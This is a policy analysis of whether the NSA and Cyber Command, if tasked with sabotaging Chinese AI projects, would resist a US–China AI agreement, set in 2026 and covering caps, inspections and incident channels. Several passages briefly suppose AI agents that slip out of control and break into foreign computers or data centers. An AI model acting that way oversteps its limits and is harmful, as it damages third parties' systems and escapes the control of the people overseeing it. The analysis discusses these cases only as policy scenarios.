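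The NSA has much of what it would need to sabotage rival AI projects, including new mission centers for China and AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was unclear how the reorganization would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. The revived Tailored Access Operations unit was due for a significant budget increase from 1 October, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The reorganization was still under way in December 2026, since former officials had told the Washington Post to expect full capacity only in January (The Daily Beast). These changes would help the agency spy on Chinese laboratories, but the reports don't show that it has been ordered to sabotage them.

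A real mission to sabotage a rival's AI project would almost certainly be secret. Olympic Games, the operation behind Stuxnet, began in 2006, but researchers did not find the malware until about 2010, and journalists did not describe the operation in detail until about 2012. China and Russia publish even less than the United States about orders for such missions, so outsiders cannot tell whether their services are preparing to sabotage American projects.

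### How the agencies use AI

The agencies openly want access to the best American models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that General Rudd announced a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force in an internal email in May 2026. The task force studies how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. A former deputy commander of Cyber Command told Politico that AI was becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations.

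The AI Security Center also works with the Commerce Department to study the hacking abilities of new models, according to Cybersecitalia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models. This work is useful for defense, but it could also train the kind of analysts who would be needed to judge a rival's project.

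The NSA wants AI for its ordinary spying too. Its cybersecurity chief said AI would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster," according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) quotes Washington Post reporting that the agency got around a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use the company's Mythos model. Anthropic had quarreled with Defense Secretary Hegseth because it wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans.

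The Army has gone further in giving AI specific jobs. In April its cyber command started Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The first agents worked in a handful of roles, including that of exploitation analyst, who studies a target's networks for ways in. In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said the command was using agents to run, defend and attack networks, with a human checking all the work for now, according to MeriTalk (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said at the same event that fear should not stop the Army from fully embracing the technology. Such agents could make it cheaper to maintain access to many laboratories at once.

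In June President Trump issued a memorandum telling the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also called for a new directive on autonomous weapons and barred the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. As reported, the memorandum covers how American agencies use AI and does not mention attacking foreign projects. The joint task force and the Army's program both started before it, so the agencies had not waited for this order, although the administration had been pushing military AI for some time.

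### Intelligence officials in AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House group on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's new job includes domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton kept his intelligence post, so the official who coordinates American AI policy is also a superior of Rudd, the NSA director, who answers to both Clayton and Hegseth.

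Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development. He told CNBC in September that AI was a "national security issue" and that other countries would keep developing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The investor David Sacks, his predecessor as White House AI chief, has supported the idea of a slowdown, though he said companies did not need anyone's permission for one.

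Clayton's view does not necessarily reflect the spies' view. He is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator who became intelligence director only in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump also opposed slowing down, and may have chosen Clayton partly because they agreed.

The choice of departments may matter more than Clayton's background. Trump named three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to his post in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). None was a diplomat. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, is absent. On 13 October, the Justice Department set up its own task force, which includes the FBI, to support Clayton's,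 according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

So far the group has worked mostly on the conduct of American companies. By mid-October it had told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in early 2027. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Some of those controls are meant to stop AI models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The group, which is led by the intelligence chief, is overseeing voluntary limits on American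 AI that do not restrict what the intelligence agencies may do.

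## Whether agencies with a sabotage mission would resist an AI agreement

Suppose the United States ordered the NSA and Cyber Command to prepare to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and a later president wanted an AI agreement with China. Whether the agencies would fight the agreement would depend heavily on what it covered. They would lose different things under a limit on training large models than under a promise not to attack data centers.

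Very few authors directly discuss whether agencies with a sabotage mission would resist an AI agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend preparing for sabotage and also propose inspections, but they don't examine how the saboteurs would view the inspectors. Press coverage of the talks between the United States and China has focused on chips, companies and the two presidents. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, came closest to the subject in the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). She doubted that China would want a discussion that "calls attention to its spying operations," but she was describing China's interests as a country, not the influence of its Ministry of State Security. Any more specific claim has to be inferred from what each agency does.

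### Four agreements and their costs

A cap on AI development would stop the United States and China from building systems beyond a set threshold, such as a maximum number of calculations in training. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A cap would give the NSA's collectors more work, because someone would have to check whether China was secretly training a forbidden model. Cyber Command would have less to do while China complied, but a cap would not outlaw sabotage, so the command could keep its footholds ready in case China cheated. Both attackers and the agencies that protect networks would have weaker AI than they would without a cap.

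A ban on attacking AI facilities would protect laboratories, data centers and perhaps the power plants that supply them. Cyber Command would lose the AI sabotage mission. The NSA's collectors would lose little if the ban did not cover espionage, but nearly as much as Cyber Command if it also covered network footholds. The defenders would face one less threat to American laboratories, provided that China complied.

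People with no stake in the mission might also oppose a ban on sabotage without a cap on AI development, because it would leave China free to build whatever it liked and remove one way to stop it. A general who made this argument to Congress might be defending his command, but the argument would still have merit.

Inspections could mean visits by foreign officials, or devices in a data center that report what its chips are doing. They would give intelligence collectors information that is hard to steal. They would also help saboteurs, because an inspector who checks a data center for forbidden training learns where its power and cooling come from and how its engineers watch for faults. Chinese officials would know this. They would also know that American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers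 reported in 1999. A government that suspects an AI sabotage mission therefore has good reason to refuse inspections, even if the agency with that mission never argues against them in its own country.

A channel for reporting incidents would require the agencies to give up the least. Each government would warn the other if, for example, it lost control of an AI system that then broke into foreign computers. The defenders would learn of some dangers earlier. The collectors might object to a warning that revealed how they had learned of the incident, and Cyber Command might have to choose between staying silent and admitting that it had lost control of one of its own AI agents.

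The table lists these gains and losses. Every entry is an inference, and no agency has taken any of these positions.

| Agreement (inferred effects) | Spying service | Cyber command | Defensive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI development | Gains monitoring work; loses stronger models for its own use | Has fewer targets, but may keep sabotage as a penalty; loses stronger models | Faces weaker AI attacks; loses stronger tools for finding flaws |
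| Ban on attacking AI facilities | Loses little unless the ban covers footholds | Loses the mission | Gains some protection for laboratories at home |
| Inspections of both sides' laboratories | Learns about the rival; has foreign inspectors near its own secret computers | Learns about targets; may lose footholds when laboratories check their networks | Learns how well laboratories protect themselves; has to guard secrets from inspectors |
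| Incident channel | Gains some information; risks revealing sources | May have to admit its own accidents | Gains earlier warnings |

On this reasoning, the same agency could support a cap but oppose a ban. Cyber Command has the most reason to oppose a ban on attacks, and the NSA's collectors have the most reason to worry about inspections at home.

### Why the agencies might resist

Agencies have defended their access more consistently than anything else, even against Cyber Command's own operations. An AI agreement could threaten that access without mentioning it. A Chinese laboratory expecting foreign inspectors would probably search its own networks first to make sure its trade secrets were hidden, and it might find American implants. The Iran case only weakly supports this argument. The 2015 nuclear deal offered Iran training in protecting its nuclear sites, and no American agency is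 publicly known to have objected.

An agreement could also end the mission. By then the agency might employ hundreds of people who had spent years learning how Chinese laboratories train models and how to spoil the result without the engineers noticing. They could use their hacking skills against other targets, but their knowledge of training runs would be much less useful. Jon Lindsay argues that persistent engagement brings Cyber Command money and rank, and his argument would apply to this mission too. In the 2022 fight over NSPM-13, the command kept most of an authority it valued, with help from allies in Congress. But that authority covered a wide range of its operations, and the command would value a single mission less.

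Inspections would bring foreigners close to secret work, a problem that also arose in nuclear arms control. In 1987 the Reagan administration was demanding that a treaty on medium-range missiles include the right to inspect Soviet sites almost anywhere at short notice. When Moscow became willing to accept, American military and intelligence officials worried that Soviet inspectors would ask to see secret American sites. Their worries led Washington to settle for inspections at listed sites, but the two countries still signed the treaty that December, and its inspections went further than any they had accepted before.

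An AI agreement would raise the same problem, because the NSA and Cyber Command are trying to run commercial models on their most secret networks. Inspectors looking for forbidden training would have to account for large groups of chips wherever they were. If the cap were 10^27 calculations and each chip did 10^15 useful calculations a second, a secret data center with 100,000 chips could reach the cap in about 116 days, while one with 5,000 chips would need more than six years. These illustrative numbers suggest that negotiators could exempt small secret sites fairly safely, unless a government linked many of them together, but could not exempt large ones.

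A cap on AI would also restrict the agencies' own tools. Spies, soldiers and defenders often disagreed in the earlier disputes, but a cap might unite them against it because all three want better AI.

Some political leaders already accept the defensive version of this argument. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he considered the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. The argument is weaker against a cap that China also obeyed, since the models available to Chinese hackers would improve more slowly too. Even so, the NSA would not have to do much to persuade a Treasury secretary with this view to oppose such a cap.

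### Why they might go along

An AI sabotage mission would be a small part of the NSA's work. If an agreement ended it, the agency would still have to spy on China, support troops and protect government networks, and it would keep watching the same laboratories. The NSA and Cyber Command gave up plans against Iran that had involved thousands of people, and no objection became public. The Iran case is less relevant if a government gives the mission to a new unit with its own budget. A unit with no other work would have much more to lose from an agreement, so putting the mission inside a large agency might reduce later resistance.

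An agency could also use its access to check whether a rival was complying. In 2015 James Clapper and John Brennan both valued the information that the Iran deal would give American intelligence. Arms control agreements have sometimes legally protected this work. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that the other used to check compliance. An AI agreement could hardly protect hacking in the same way, because each side would have to leave the other's hackers inside its laboratories' networks. Intelligence collectors would therefore gain an important job, but the agreement would not authorize it. The people who build destructive tools would gain less, since monitoring requires few of their skills.

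An agreement might keep sabotage as the penalty for cheating, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja want. Cyber Command would then have reason to support a cap, because the threshold would establish when to prepare an attack. But it would also have an interest in a finding that China had cheated, since a finding of compliance would leave its saboteurs with nothing to do. If the same officer continued to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, his organizations would collect the evidence of cheating and also carry out the punishment.

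The Iranian record is somewhat reassuring about this conflict of interest. After Trump left the nuclear deal, the CIA's director still told senators that Iran was technically complying, although a different answer would have pleased the president. But the CIA did not stand to gain a large new mission by finding that Iran was violating the deal. The usual gain/loss decision would also apply, and an officer who leads both organizations might sometimes prefer to keep watching a cheater rather than sabotage it.

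Leaders can also order an agency to comply. Cyber Command reportedly stopped planning against Russia in 2025 on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders. The United States changed its policy toward Russia's UN resolution in 2009 without a change of NSA director. Obeying an order for a short time is easy, but over ten years an agency could comply fully and still ask each new administration to reconsider. Each new president would also depend on the agency for evidence of whether the agreement was working.

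### Differences from the earlier cases

Private companies own the leading American AI projects, and companies run many of China's, whereas Iran's government owned the centrifuges at Natanz. A cap could prevent those companies from making their next products. They would have more money at stake than any agency and could lobby openly, so an agency that disliked the cap might stay silent and leave the lobbying to them. Outsiders would then find it very hard to tell how much the agency had influenced the outcome.

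The companies would not always side with the agencies. They might support a ban on attacking AI facilities, even against Cyber Command, because it would protect their property. Their executives also disagree about the technology. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the risk of people losing control of superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid that loss of control.

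Private ownership also makes an agreement harder to carry out. Obama could shelve the plans against Iran on his own authority because his agencies had made them. A president who wanted American companies to stop training larger models, or to admit Chinese inspectors, would probably need a new law. Congress would then debate the agreement, giving the agencies' allies there a chance to weaken it.

The Iran deal also placed no limits on American agencies, but an AI agreement binding both countries might restrict their hacking, their AI tools or both.

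China could also retaliate with its own sabotage far more effectively than Iran could. American companies own some of the most valuable AI facilities in the world, so defenders have more reason to want a mutual ban than they did in 2015.

International inspectors had decades of experience with uranium before they began monitoring the Iran deal. They would have less experience with AI, so in the first years of an AI agreement, governments might have to rely on their intelligence agencies to learn whether it was working. That would give the agencies more influence over the agreement's survival than they had over the Iran deal's.

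### The US–China talks of 2026

The talks that the two governments began in September 2026 have so far produced only a channel for incidents, a version of the mildest agreement. Before the first meeting, sources told Reuters that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. According to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), American officials had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. They also worried that China might build a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. This agenda covers the actions of AI systems and private companies, but not deliberate actions by the NSA or the Ministry of State Security.

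Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and the Chinese side did not immediately accept the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two governments reached an agreement within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI." Both governments promised a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a direct channel for incidents, but neither announcement limits what anyone may build or attack.

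The next round was due in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent's 10 November speech on the plans. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

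Bessent afterward told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not operate on its own in major military action. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version that covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put it in writing. VOA notes that no written statement included the new understanding.

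This understanding could restrict an agency's own operations. The Army's cyber command already uses AI agents to attack networks, with a human checking the work for now. If the understanding applied to hacking, the Army could not remove that check. But nobody has published a definition of "major military action," so a commander could decide that breaking into a server doesn't count. The NSA could also treat its spying as something other than a military decision. Agencies have little reason to resist an understanding they can interpret this freely.

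It is unclear whether the dialogue met again. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month and suggested that it discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Who took part

Economic officials ran the AI talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists He, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as attending the September meeting. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held the dialogue within their existing trade consultations. In Shenzhen, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump. None of these accounts mentions the NSA, Cyber Command or the Ministry of State Security.

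Intelligence officials may still have helped to write the instructions, or attended without appearing in the reports. Even so, their absence from the reports contrasts with 2015, when officials from the Ministry of State Security helped negotiate the Obama–Xi pledge. If such officials openly join the AI talks, the most likely reason is that the talks have reached a subject their agencies care about.

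The incident channel could eventually do this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a break-in that used AI. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who could not see how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

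An AI sabotage mission would make LaRoche's problem worse. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data center by accident and Washington sent a warning. If China knew that Cyber Command was preparing to attack such data centers, it might read the warning as a cover story. American officials might have to show the company's logs to be believed, and perhaps say what their own hackers had not done. The NSA would object that statements about its hackers reveal something about its operations, and it would be right. The dispute would be over the details of an alert rather than a vote on a treaty.

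So far, the publicly reported dispute within the American government has been about chips. Bessent, Rubio and Greer wanted tighter export controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted looser ones. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent won just before the trip to Asia. No similar dispute over hacking became public, probably because the talks were unlikely to restrict it.

The absence of a cap can be explained without resistance from the agencies. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins the race wins. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." By the first test of influence, an agency's objection to a cap would be weak evidence of its power today, because the president already agrees with it.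 The question becomes harder to settle only under a president who wants more limits on AI than Trump does.

### Signs to watch for

Congressional testimony would be one of the earliest signs of whether the agencies would resist an agreement. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, CNA reports, so from January different members will lead the committees that question General Rudd. At least one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA. Listeners would learn little from a general's answer to a friendly senator's leading question, as Nakasone's appearance in 2022 showed, but much more if he volunteered an objection to his own president's proposal. They could also compare what officials say about evidence, since an officer who was sure that nobody could tell whether China was obeying a cap would have to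 explain why he was equally sure that his agency could recognize a dangerous Chinese project in time to sabotage it.

Leaks would be harder to interpret. Shortly before a vote or a summit, opponents of an agreement might give reporters secret evidence that China was cheating. But the evidence could be accurate, and the leaker might work for a department that has no hackers. It would help to compare the leaks with the intelligence agencies' formal assessment. If leaks about cheating kept appearing while the assessment found that China was complying, someone who disagreed with the finding would be trying to reach the public, though outsiders might never learn who.

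An agency might also support an agreement in exchange for exemptions or money. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but only with safeguards that included a strong program of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. After the treaty passed, underground testing continued for decades. An AI agency might ask for secret data centers exempt from inspection, a right to use models above the cap, or permission to keep its footholds. An exemption for a few thousand chips would protect secrets with little risk to the cap, but an exemption for all national security work would let either government move its forbidden training into an intelligence agency.

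An operation against a rival laboratory during negotiations would look like the clearest sign that an agency was resisting an agreement, but it could badly mislead observers. The explosion at Natanz in April 2021 came during talks, but the planning had probably begun before them. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip rules two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen. The move was hostile, but Bessent, the official leading the AI talks, had pushed for it. Shortly before the summit, the press also reported a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, but nothing suggests that Chinese spies wanted the story to come out then.

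Outsiders would need to know who approved an attack and whether the president had wanted the talks to succeed before they could treat it as resistance by an agency. If the authority to approve attacks has been delegated, an attack may be neither an attempt to sabotage the talks nor loyal service. An officer could approve an operation that had been in preparation for months without knowing what the diplomats were about to propose.
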